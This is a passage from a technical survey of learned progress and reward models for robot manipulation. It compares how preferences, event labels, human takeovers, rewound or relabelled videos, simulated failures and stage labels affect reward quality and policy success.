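The progress loss L_prog trains the model to predict the time label t/T for each frame of the first video, but only if that video shows a success. The success loss L_succ trains it to output 1 for frames in which the task is complete and 0 for earlier ones. The preference loss L_pref trains it to judge which of the two videos fulfils the instruction better. If q is the probability the model assigns to the first video being better, the loss is −log q when the first video is better and −log(1 − q) when the second is.

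The pairs come from three sources:

- **Executions of different quality.** Both videos show the same task, for example a demonstration and a failed attempt. The failed attempt needs no progress value.
- **Different tasks.** The instruction belongs to only one of the videos, which counts as the better one. The progress target for the other is zero throughout. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so the model can't always tell the videos apart by the laboratory they show.
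- **Rewound videos.** A successful clip competes with a version of itself that runs partly or wholly backwards.

All clips have eight frames, so the model can't use length to score an execution. A model that predicts only elapsed time gives both clips in a pair the same score, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair, which is no better than guessing.

A pair can also rule out a model that follows the usual hand motion, but only if the hand moves normally and the task still fails. The training data includes only the failures that the laboratories happened to record. That data evidently did not teach Robometer to tell two drawers apart, since training robots on Robometer's scores made them open the wrong drawer more often in experiments by Luo, Xu and colleagues.

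Recordings that continue after the task is done have unreliable time labels, but they can also be used for preferences. For most sources, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues watched ten videos and set a common cut-off, usually at 80% to 95% of the recording's length. Where the end points varied too much, they used the videos only for preferences. These videos included the 108,118 recordings in the Galaxea collection and 37,030 clips from EPIC-KITCHENS-100.

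### What preferences and failures added

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer with progress labels only, then with preferences but no failed executions, and finally with preferences and failed executions. The table gives results for scenes absent from the training data and for LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks. The models in the LIBERO rows were trained only on simulated data. They all used 1,709 successes from other LIBERO tasks, and the model in the last row also used 1,929 failures.

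| Test | Training | VOC (Pearson) | Kendall's tau | Success-failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen scenes | Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Unseen scenes | With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Unseen scenes | With preferences and failed executions | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| LIBERO-90 | Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| LIBERO-90 | With preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
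| LIBERO-90 | With preferences and failed executions | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On unseen scenes, VOC hardly changed, while the success-failure gap quadrupled. If ties were rare, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 66% to 77% with preferences and to 82% with failed executions. On LIBERO-90, adding preferences lowered VOC but improved the other two measures.

More than half of the improvement on unseen scenes came before the model was trained on any failed executions. The preferences at that stage could come only from videos of different tasks and from rewound videos. Those preferences penalised a score that rises in every video, but they can't have taught the model what a dropped cup looks like.

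The improved rewards also sped up policy learning. On two LIBERO-90 tasks, with five runs each, robots learned fastest using rewards from the model trained with preferences and failures.

The way the model compares two videos also mattered. In another version, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues scored each execution separately and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the two scores. On unseen scenes this version had a tau of only 0.325, about the same as progress labels alone, although its gap was 0.24. They think the joint comparison works better because the network can relate frames in one video directly to frames in the other.

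### What a preference leaves open

The robot's reward comes from Robometer's progress output, not its preference output. The preference loss affects the progress output only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share. Even a preference applied directly to the final progress score would not determine the scores at earlier frames, as the earlier example with the dropped cup shows. The robot drops the cup at frame 7, and its empty hand continues to the shelf. The table compares three possible ways to score this execution, assuming that a smooth success ends at 1.

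| Score | Frame 6 | Frame 7 | Frame 9 | Frame 10 | Reward for the drop | Ranks the success higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | No |
| Late fall | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Task progress | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | Yes |

The late-falling score gives the same final result as true progress, so a preference between the two executions can't distinguish the two measures, and neither can tau or the success-failure gap. Yet the late-falling score rewards the robot for dropping the cup and penalizes it by 0.7 for opening its hand three frames later. A robot can still learn from such a reward because the total for the execution is right, but it needs more practice to identify which action caused the loss.

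Nie and colleagues raise this objection to outcome labels and trajectory preferences in general. Gu and colleagues add that in long tasks the decisive mistake can happen at any stage.

### Learning from drops and recoveries

Event2Reward, the method by Nie and colleagues, compares moments within one execution. For a cup that slips and that the robot then picks up again, an annotator marks a reference moment a before the loss, a moment r when the robot has restored the lost state, and the interval between them. If p_t is the model's score for a frame in which the cup is lost, the loss is

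ℓ = max(0, p_t − min(p_a, p_r) + m)²

The margin m is normally 0.1 and shrinks when the reference scores are close to zero. If a model that tracks elapsed time gives 0.6 before the slip, 0.7 while the cup lies on the table and 0.9 after the recovery, the loss is (0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1)² = 0.04. The loss is zero if the score for the cup on the table is 0.5 or lower, so nobody has to decide how much progress the robot lost.

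Three similar losses cover other events. During a stall, the score must stay within 0.02 of the reference. If the robot makes no further progress before the recording ends, the score must not rise above the reference. If the robot loses something and never recovers it, the score must fall by at least 0.1.

A score that only predicts elapsed time can't satisfy the training losses for drops, because it is always higher after the drop than before. A score that follows the hand sometimes can, because the hand has to return to the table to pick up a dropped cup, and that movement also suggests a setback. Executions in which the cup stays on the table and the hand moves on are more useful for discouraging scores that follow the hand. In the main joint training stage, unrecovered drops make up about 12% of the images and recovered drops about 3.5%.

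The event losses don't set a scale for the scores. If every score is close to zero, the only remaining penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 for an unrecovered loss. Nie and colleagues therefore keep time labels for successful executions without setbacks. In Event2Reward, the time labels spread the scores between 0 and 1, and the events correct the direction of the scores where time and progress diverge.

To label events, Nie and colleagues started with 99,198 real robot recordings and kept 72,592, of which 46,958 were failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first searched each whole recording for events, then examined more closely spaced frames around each event. People annotated the same recordings without seeing the model's labels, and other reviewers settled the disagreements.

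On the 8,146 recordings from RoboArena, GPT-5.6 Sol and the human annotators chose the same main category 87.6% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 recordings with conflicts or missing details and sided with the human annotator in 1,079 and with GPT-5.6 Sol in 230. Replacing the human annotators with the model would therefore have introduced errors in roughly one recording in eight. In a sample of 800 recordings without an apparent conflict, auditors corrected 3.25%.

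### Events against preferences

Nie and colleagues tested their objection on four long LIBERO tasks. All versions of the reward model started from the same network, which had already been trained on time labels. Some were then trained further on preferences between successful and failed executions, or on event comparisons from the same recordings. Every version supplied a potential for shaping a true success reward.

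The table's first results column covers failures in which the robot permanently lost something, and gives the share of later frames that the model scored lower than the frame before the loss. The last two columns give the policies' average success rate over all of practice and their success rate at the end.

| Reward model's training | Frames scored lower after a loss | Range of scores in an execution | Success during practice | Success at the end |
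|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned reward | – | – | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Time labels | 41.6% | 0.59 | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time labels and preferences | 48.6% | 0.57 | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Events | 58.9% | 0.002 | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Time labels and events | 54.5% | 0.51 | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Preferences added almost nothing to the policies' success, even though the model's preference output picked the successful execution in 95% of new pairs. Too little of what the model learned from preferences carried over to its progress output to improve the reward. When events were used without time labels, all scores fell within a range of about 0.002, which is too narrow to guide a policy.

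In nearly half of cases, even the best version scored the frame after a loss no lower than the frame before it. Such a modest correction came with a surprisingly large gain in success. The five runs per task varied widely, and all five used the same trained reward model, so training that model again might give a different result. A control trained on the same mixture of recordings with the event loss switched off had 19.1% success during practice, so the mixture itself is unlikely to explain the gain.

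This result is compatible with Robometer's ablation. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues mostly measured how well final scores rank executions, which preferences address directly. Their preferences also included mismatched instructions and rewound videos, whereas Nie and colleagues used only pairs of a success and a failure. Nie and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a preference about the outcome is a poor substitute for knowing when the loss happened, but weaker evidence against preferences as part of a larger training mixture.

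The full Event2Reward model also did better than Robometer on 40 LIBERO tasks, after both received the same 200 recordings for each group of ten tasks. Average success was 62.5% with Event2Reward, 48.0% with Robometer, 47.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 44.4% with the success reward alone. The models also differ in their underlying network, their earlier training data and their use of a goal image, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the event labels.

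Nie and colleagues trained policies on real robots for 30 minutes on three insertion tasks, such as pushing a plug into a socket, and three tasks with larger objects. People judged success during training.

| Reward | Insertion tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Each task had three training runs, with 20 test attempts per run. The clearest advantage was on insertion, where a robot can lose alignment by a few millimetres with little change in the image.

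### How much event labels cost

For each real-robot task, Event2Reward needed event labels on five flawed executions, which took a person about one minute to label. This adds little work for someone who is already setting up the task and judging its successes.

The large annotated collection took far more effort to build, and its benefit is less certain. Nie and colleagues compared Event2Reward with a version that skipped training on that collection but still received event labels for the target tasks. On ten LIBERO tasks, training on the collection raised average success during practice by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval −2.5 to 9.2). With only four recordings per task for adaptation, the gain was 4.1 points (95% interval −0.6 to 8.9). Most of the value may therefore come from a few labels on the target task.

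Trajectory preferences are more useful when nobody can label the new task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues built their preferences from existing outcome labels, instructions and edited videos, without extra human comparisons, and applied their reward model, Robometer, to new tasks without adapting it. The two kinds of label can also be used together, because trajectory preferences help to rank finished attempts and the other kind of label shows where the score should fall.

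### A human takeover as an event label

ProgressFlip, by Gu and colleagues, gets event labels from the takeovers that operators already perform. An operator watches the robot work, takes control when it is about to fail, repairs the situation and hands control back. The program records the time of the takeover, so nobody has to label the video afterwards.

Like TimeRewarder, the model predicts the signed time between two images, scaled to a number Δ from −1 to 1. For demonstrations and human recoveries, the target is the actual time difference. Pairs from before a takeover get a different loss:

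ℓ = max(0, Δ + 0.1)

The penalty is 0.6 for a prediction of +0.5, 0.1 for a prediction of 0, and 0 for any prediction at or below −0.1. A model that always predicts forward progress therefore can't fit these pairs.

Gu and colleagues also tried giving failures an exact negative target, as if the robot undid one second of work every second. They measured how often frames shortly after a takeover scored higher than frames shortly before it, where guessing gives 50%. With the exact target, this fell from 91.8% to 60.1% in a table-clearing task, but only from 81.3% to 77.9% in a task of mixing a whiskey sour. The exact target is wrong for a stalled robot, which has not undone any work, and the looser loss avoids most of that error.

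The labels are still rough, because Gu and colleagues divide each task into stages and count everything from the start of a stage to the takeover as failure. If the robot approaches a glass correctly for three seconds and then fumbles the grasp, the approach counts as failure too. Pairs from such segments make up only 1% to 1.5% of the training data, and demonstrations of the same approach presumably reduce the effect of the wrong labels.

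On real-robot recordings, TimeRewarder had a VOC of 99.8% but scored frames after a takeover higher than frames before the takeover only 49.2% of the time. ProgressFlip had a VOC of 99.9% and scored the later frames higher 69.8% of the time. The test favours ProgressFlip because takeovers also supplied its training labels, whereas TimeRewarder learned only from demonstrations.

Gu and colleagues used the scores to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate most. Across four simulated and two real tasks, average success was 70.8% with ProgressFlip and 59.2% with STEAM, which learns from demonstrations in both directions. Every policy also gave extra weight to stages where the robot often failed. On the two real tasks, removing that extra weight lowered ProgressFlip's success from 83.3% to 43.3%, while replacing its scores with STEAM's lowered it to 61.7%. The policies imitated fixed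 recordings, so they had little chance to exploit errors in the scores.

ProgressFlip had no advantage on a simulated pouring task, where it and STEAM both reached 52%. When the robot failed, it usually spilled liquid on the table. Operators could not undo a spill and had to step in before it happened, so the recordings contained few clear examples of this failure for the model to learn from.

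## Artificial failures made from successful videos

Event labels and human takeovers both require recordings of a robot failing. Several reward models instead make their bad examples from videos of success by playing them backwards, cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Another treats whatever the policy does in training as inferior to the demonstrations. Nobody has to stage or annotate a failure, so a laboratory can apply these methods to the million recordings in Open X-Embodiment as easily as to five of its own.

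### Rewinding

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, play a successful video forwards to a random frame i, then backwards for k frames, and discard the rest. Up to frame i, the target is the time label t/T. After that it falls by the same steps, so the frame shown j steps after the turn has the target (i − j)/T. For the ten-frame cup video with i = 6 and k = 4, the new clip looks like this:

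| Position in the new clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score of a frame counter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The hand lifts the cup to shelf height, puts it back on the table and lets go. A frame counter had zero loss on the original video, but on this one its squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.2.

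Each original frame has the same target on the way back as on the way up, so frame 4, for example, has a target of 0.4 both times. A model that takes one image at a time learns nothing new from rewinding, because it already has the same images with the same labels. Rewinding can correct only a model that takes a sequence of images and relies on how long the sequence has been running. A score that follows the hand fits the rewound clip perfectly, just as it fits a reversed test video.

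ReWiND's network takes a sequence of frames. Two frozen pretrained networks turn the images and the instruction into embeddings, and a small transformer combines these into a score for each frame. Zhang and colleagues worried that the transformer would rely on each frame's position in the video, so they mark the position of only the first frame. The transformer could still work out how many frames it has seen, because the marked frame's share of an average over t frames is 1/t. Rewinding makes this count a poor guide to progress even if the network recovers it. The team rewinds 80% of the training clips, some by only three frames at the end to imitate a near miss. A fifth of the clips have an instruction from another video and a target score of zero for every frame.

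### What rewinding added

To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained separate policies on 17 simulated tasks absent from the reward model's training data. They kept videos of two failures, two near misses and two successes from each task, and measured how well each video's average score ranked them. The table gives rank correlations for this test and for the frame order of new successful videos.

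| Version of ReWiND | Frame order in successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position marked on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No extra wordings of the instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| No demonstrations from the same simulator | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Rewinding videos clearly helped the network rank attempts that a policy had actually made. Marking every frame's position improved the frame order but worsened the ranking, as one would expect if the network had started counting frames. Video-Language Critic, which Zhang and colleagues trained only on successful demonstrations, had a wider gap between the two, scoring 0.62 for frame order and −0.18 for ranking. Rewording the instructions in additional ways made nearly as much difference as rewinding, and demonstrations from the same simulator made far more.

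The test provides less evidence about failures in which the arm moves normally. In the one failed attempt that Zhang and colleagues plot, the arm gets stuck near a button, and in such cases the hand's position is a fair guide to progress.

Policies trained with the complete model's rewards reached 79% success on eight new simulated tasks after 100,000 steps of practice (the mean of the middle half of the runs), about twice the figure for Video-Language Critic. On a low-cost two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68% with the complete model's rewards, and from 8% to 10% with Video-Language Critic's.

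All these policies also received a bonus for true success, which a person signaled on the real robot. In simulation the bonus was 200 and an attempt lasted at most 128 steps, so a robot could not earn more by waiting at a high score than by succeeding. The simulated robots learned almost nothing from the bonus alone, so they needed the learned score too. It is unknown how much rewinding contributed to their learning, because the ablations cover recorded videos and not policy training.

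### Cutting videos short and changing the instruction

RoboReward, the model by Lee and colleagues, grades a whole video from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. All the demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment count as a 5, so they had to create the lower-graded examples themselves.

Two methods turn successful videos into artificial failures. Clipping ends a video at an early, middle or late point and keeps the instruction. Relabelling changes the instruction instead, leaving the video as it is. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" would count as partial progress and "clean the pot on the stove" as none. To produce these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans the alternatives, and a smaller language model writes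 one instruction for each grade of progress. GPT-5 mini then rejects any set of instructions that doesn't fit.

A pure time predictor fails when the instruction changes because the same frames now need two different scores. The cup video has a grade of 5 with "put the cup on the shelf" and 1 with "wipe the table", but any function of the frames alone gives the same output for both. An output of 3 is wrong by 2 both times, while an output of 5 is right once and wrong by 4 once. The average error is 2 for every output between 1 and 5. The same argument applies to a score that follows the hand, which rewinding does not correct.

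A model can still get around this, and around Video-Language Critic's captions, by checking only that the instruction fits the objects and otherwise tracking the hand. It then still gives a 5 to an empty hand over the shelf. This shortcut is harder to use with near-miss instructions. If the instruction asks for the cup to be upside down on the shelf, all the objects match, and only the final state shows that the task failed.

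Clipping gives weaker evidence against tracking elapsed time. Halfway through a smooth video, about half of the task is done and about half of the usual time has passed, so a model that knows how long the task normally takes can match the grades using elapsed time. Clipping does correct a model that treats the last frame of any video as completion.

### The RoboReward benchmark

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, all available by the end of 2025, on 2,831 videos from 23 collections. A person had checked every grade. Error is the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest error at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version came fourth at 0.845, and the weakest model had an error of 1.607.

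GPT-5 mini's second place is somewhat suspect, because the model also planned and checked the artificial labels, and the human checkers could see its reasoning. On RoboArena, where human evaluators graded real attempts, its error was 0.862. Qwen3-VL 8B, the general-purpose model from which Lee and colleagues built RoboReward 8B, had a slightly lower error there, 0.847, although it came only seventh overall.

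Results vary widely between robots. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place videos, but 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels and 1.20 on VIOLA, a set of household tasks. The untrained Qwen3-VL 8B did better on the last two, with errors of 1.09 and 0.70. Training on artificial failures can therefore make a model's judgement worse on some robots while improving the average.

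The grades were good enough to train a real arm on two tasks that were new to both the policy and the reward model. The reward came only at the end of each attempt. The table gives success over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

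Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave a 5 to a failed attempt in which the gripper slid off to the side and the drawer stayed shut. Its description of the video had the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model infers the usual sequence of events from partial evidence. RoboReward makes such mistakes too, as its many false success signals in the bowl task showed.

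### Treating the policy's own attempts as worse

PROGRESSOR, by Ayalew and colleagues, takes its bad examples from the policy in training. Its network receives a start image i, the current image j and a goal image g, and its target is the share of the frames already covered:

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|

With frame 1 as the start and frame 10 as the goal, frame 6 of the cup video has the target 5/9, or about 0.56. This is still a time label. The network outputs a normal distribution with mean μ instead of a single number, because repeated movements and a shaky camera can make progress uncertain. The reward is

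r = μ − 0.4H

where H is the entropy of the distribution, which grows with its spread, so the robot earns less in states that the network finds ambiguous.

During practice, the network keeps training on the expert videos. For images from the policy's own attempts, the target is 0.9 times the network's current estimate. After ten full corrections, the score for an image of an empty hand over a shelf with no cup on it would fall from 0.9 to 0.31. The expert videos don't contain that image, so training on them won't raise its score again as long as the network can tell a shelf with a cup from one without.

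The method never asks whether an attempt succeeded, so it lowers the score of real successes as well. Expert videos pull that score back up, and the two effects settle at a compromise. With squared errors, a simplification of the real loss, and w images of the shelved cup from the policy for every one from an expert, the score ends at

μ = 1 / (1 + 0.1w)

This is 0.91 when there are as many policy images as expert images, and 0.5 when there are ten times as many. A policy that succeeds often therefore lowers its own reward. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) instead pulls the estimates towards zero, which under the same simplification would give 0.5 even for equal numbers.

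Something like this seems to have happened in PROGRESSOR's simulated reaching task. The policy succeeded early but got worse with more practice, and it declined less in a version without the correction. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction was penalising behaviour that already resembled the expert's. The correction helped on harder tasks, most of all on door opening and hammering. The tests covered six tasks, with 100 demonstrations each and no reward from the simulator. PROGRESSOR did better than five other methods, including Rank2Reward, on most of the tasks. On reaching and drawer opening, it beat all five even without the correction.

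For the real-robot test, Ayalew and colleagues recorded 20 successes and 20 failures for each of four tasks, with failures such as a gripper missing a drawer handle by a few centimetres. They then trained a policy on the recordings, weighting each action by scores from a reward model trained on EPIC-KITCHENS. On average, this led to more successes than plain imitation or weighting by scores from GVL, R3M or VIP. The advantage was clearest in opening a drawer and pushing a block, while GVL did about as well at placing a cup and closing a drawer.

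The network was not updated during that test, so the result is not evidence that lowering scores on the policy's attempts helps. The only artificial negatives used to train the network were frames from unrelated videos, with a target of −1. A goal image probably helped too, since a closed drawer looks different from an open one wherever the gripper ends up.

### The missing pictures

Rewinding, clipping and relabelling all reuse frames from successes, so no edited video shows an empty hand over the shelf while the cup lies on the table. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, object that such editing never produces a collision, a missed grasp or a drop. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, likewise say that it misses the failures robots actually make. PROGRESSOR avoids this problem by using attempts from a policy in training, which does drop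 cups, but it has no labels showing which attempts failed.

The table shows which shortcuts each kind of editing penalises.

| What the score follows | Rewinding | Clipping | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames so far, relative to the task's usual length | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position of the hand | No | No | Yes |
| Position of the hand, if the instruction fits the objects | No | No | Only near misses |

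Rewound footage can also show physically impossible events, as with the nuts that fly from the plate back into the cup. Zhang and colleagues answer that such sequences never occur when a robot practises, so their scores can't mislead it. They are right about the scores, but these clips are also the network's only examples of progress being lost. If the network learns to associate lost progress with nuts flying upwards, that teaches it nothing about spills.

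### Do edited videos help with real failures?

The best reply to the objection is that edited videos take almost no effort to make, and models trained on them get better results. For ReWiND, the gain appeared on attempts by actual policies, though only in simulation. For RoboReward, the gain depends on which results one looks at. Lee and colleagues trained the 4B version on three data mixtures, each including 7,337 RoboArena recordings with their human grades.

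| Training data | Error, all 23 collections | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures cut the error by two fifths across the whole benchmark but made no difference on RoboArena, the only collection with real failures. The overall figure weights all 23 collections equally, so RoboArena contributes only a twenty-third of it. The other 22 contain successes, some clipped or relabelled in the same way as the training videos. Outside RoboArena, a model trained without edited videos had seen only top grades in training, so it unsurprisingly gave too many of them.

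Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one type of robot don't generalise broadly and that artificial failures provide the missing variety. The benchmark supports this for wrong instructions and unfinished tasks. It contains no real drops or spills on the other robots, so it can't show whether artificial failures help with those.

The RoboArena column is also a demanding test, because the training data already included thousands of real attempts on the same type of robot. ReWiND's training data had no failures, and rewinding helped there. Mismatched instructions and rewound videos also helped Robometer before it had learned from any failed executions. Edited videos probably help most when a laboratory has no recorded failures, and help little when it has many from its own robot.

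Training on artificial failures doesn't stop a reward model from giving high scores to failed attempts that follow the usual motion. Robometer was trained on both rewound videos and real failures, but Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that its score for one failed pour rose to 0.77 as the cup moved, while a person gave the attempt 0.4.

### Turning one success into new failures

A simulator can produce images that can't be made by editing existing videos. In simulation, Fang and colleagues shift the point where the gripper closes so that it misses the object, or twist the arm in transit until the object falls. The target score rises until the mishap and then declines. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model's average error was 0.081 with failures in the training data and 0.131 without. The test videos contain the same kinds of failure as the training data, scored by the same rules. The version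 trained without failures wasn't given edited videos in their place, so the experiment doesn't show that simulated failures are better than rewound or clipped ones. On real recordings from DROID, the full model's error was 0.259.

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) uses a video-generating model instead of a simulator. The method changes the robot's actions at key moments of a successful demonstration, for example by closing the gripper late, and the model generates video of what would follow. Because the model can generate events that wouldn't really happen, automatic checks discard clips with severe visual errors or movements that don't match the intended actions.

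Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used one successful demonstration to rebuild a real scene in simulation, then replayed the demonstration with a single fault at a chosen stage, such as an early release or a failed grip. After Robometer was trained further on ten such recordings per task, its scores led to an average success rate of at least 60% on three real tasks, compared with 40% for the original Robometer. With 25 or 30 recordings per task, it ranked recorded attempts less accurately than the original did, though the longer training that came with the extra data may have caused this. The adapted versions also learned from successful demonstrations of the same tasks, and the robot trials did not include a version adapted only on successes, so some of the gain may not be due to the failure recordings.

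## Real failures, stage labels and outcome labels

Edited copies of successful videos can't show a robot actually dropping an object, and recordings of real drops are scarce. Some researchers therefore collect failures. Others label the recordings they have, marking where each stage of a task begins or whether the attempt succeeded.

### Describing failures and showing them

Tian and colleagues found that reward models agree with people less as tasks get harder. They also added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, with GPT-5 as the VLM, to test whether the examples help.

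Tian and colleagues first used a language model to condense the RoboArena evaluators' comments on each task into short descriptions of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go. These descriptions improved GVL's agreement with people little or not at all. They then added images from real executions that showed each failure. Agreement rose by about 8% on picking and placing and on pushing and pulling, where failures such as a missed grasp are easy to see, but the images weren't enough for tool use.

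Finally, they added a score for every moment of a failed execution. This raised agreement by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one execution, the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper at frame 20. GVL's score fell sharply there only when its prompt included a scored failure.

Tian and colleagues generated the scores for these examples with GVL rather than by hand. They had GVL score a pair of executions ten times, kept the scores whose totals ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and used those for the worse execution as examples. The totals can rank a pair correctly even if the scores drop at the wrong frame. Part of the gain may also come from having any worked example, since a single successful one had tripled GVL's correlation with frame order on difficult two-armed tasks. The experiment is stronger evidence that verbal descriptions are weak. It also answers the objection that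 VLMs have already seen enough accidents on the internet, because GPT-5 had that training and still scored failures too generously.

### Why few public datasets contain failures

Someone usually has to run a robot policy's motor commands on a robot, and reset the scene afterwards, to find out what they do. Bad answers from a language model are easier to collect, because the model can produce thousands in parallel and people can judge them by reading.

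Many failures happen during debugging and routine use, but laboratories that train robots by imitation filter them out. Companies have their own reasons to withhold them, and in self-driving, for example, most recordings of dangerous situations are proprietary. Tian and colleagues mainly ask laboratories and companies to stop discarding the failures they already have, which would cost much less than causing new ones.

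### A large collection of simulated failures

Robots can fail in a simulator without damaging anything. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an existing policy on 85 simulated tasks and kept all 124,354 attempts, of which 85,969 failed. Labels for 29,500 of them, across 50 tasks, also describe what went wrong, when it happened and whether the robot recovered.

The progress labels don't use elapsed time. Each task has P phases, and phase p has N_p steps. If C_{p,t} is the set of steps in that phase that are complete at time t and still hold, progress is

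A_t = (1/P) Σ |C_{p,t}| / N_p

Suppose the cup task has four phases, each with one step: holding the cup, raising it, bringing it over the shelf and setting it down. In the ten-frame execution with the dropped cup, two of the four steps are satisfied at frame 6, so progress is 0.5. At frame 7 the cup falls and progress drops to 0. Moving the empty hand, waiting and retrying don't increase it.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a VLM, did most of the labelling. Its failure-type labels matched a human reference 82.2% of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

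Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels. Its reward is the change in predicted progress, plus the predicted success at the end, minus penalties for the failures it detects. They then trained policies on five tasks and tested each policy in 100 scenes per task.

| Reward during practice | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
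| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

Progress scores alone worked no better than the plain success signal, although their average error was only 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that also learned to detect failures had a slightly larger error, 0.096, so its advantage can't come from better progress estimates and probably comes from the penalties. Many mistakes, such as closing the gripper beside the object, don't undo a completed step, so they leave progress unchanged and a progress reward doesn't discourage them.

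The model also recognised success far better than published models. It scored a random success above a random failure 99.5% of the time, compared with 75% for Robometer and 52% for the larger version of RoboReward. But it had trained on the same tasks, in the same simulator, as the test used. A version trained only on outcomes reached 99.7%, so recognising success seems easy for a model that has seen many failures of the same tasks.

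### Tying progress to named stages

Stage labels address a different fault of time labels. Under time labels, a demonstrator who spends longer on a stage appears to make more progress in it. The effect is large in long tasks. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that time labels for the same state of a shirt, such as fully flattened, could range from 0.2 to 0.8.

Their annotators mark where each stage of a video begins and ends. If stage k takes L_{i,k} of the T_i frames in video i, its share of the task is the average over all M videos:

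α_k = (1/M) Σ L_{i,k} / T_i

A frame t in stage k, which runs from frame s_k to frame e_k, gets the label

y_t = (α_1 + … + α_{k−1}) + α_k · (t − s_k) / (e_k − s_k)

In the two cup demonstrations from earlier, gripping, lifting and carrying take up 30%, 30% and 40% of the quick video, and 15%, 65% and 20% of the one with the long pause. The average shares are 22.5%, 47.5% and 30%, so the lifted cup has the label 0.7 in both videos instead of the time labels 0.6 and 0.8.

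Within a stage, however, the label still rises with elapsed time. During the ten-frame pause, it rises from 0.225 to 0.59 even though nothing moves. A stage that is slow for everyone still accounts for more of the label's range, as it would in a value function.

SARM first predicts the current stage of the task, then the progress within that stage. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, but left those recordings out of the training data. SARM's only training examples of lost progress are therefore rewound videos, as in ReWiND.

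SARM classified 36 real attempts at folding a shirt, of which a third succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. It put 35 in the right category, compared with 30 for a version without rewinding and 27 for ReWiND. For unloading dishes, the figures were 30, 27 and 28, in the same order. Stage labels thus helped much more with the shirt, where the time a stage takes varies greatly, than with the shorter dish task.

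Chen and colleagues also used the scores to improve a policy trained by imitation on 200 hours of shirt folding. They gave more weight to demonstrated actions that were followed by a rise in the score.

| Demonstrations used | Success from a flattened shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
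| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Twelve trials are few, but SARM's advantage over ReWiND appears in both tests. Imitating fixed recordings is a mild test of a score, however.

### Marking mistakes inside successful videos

Wang and colleagues keep the recordings with mistakes. Their progress model, REMORA, uses stage labels much like SARM's, and annotators also mark the frames in which something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. If the target was rising by α per frame and had reached v, then during an error of L frames it falls in each frame by

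β = min(α, v/L)

The second term keeps the target from dropping below zero. After the error, the target rises linearly to the value required at the end of the stage.

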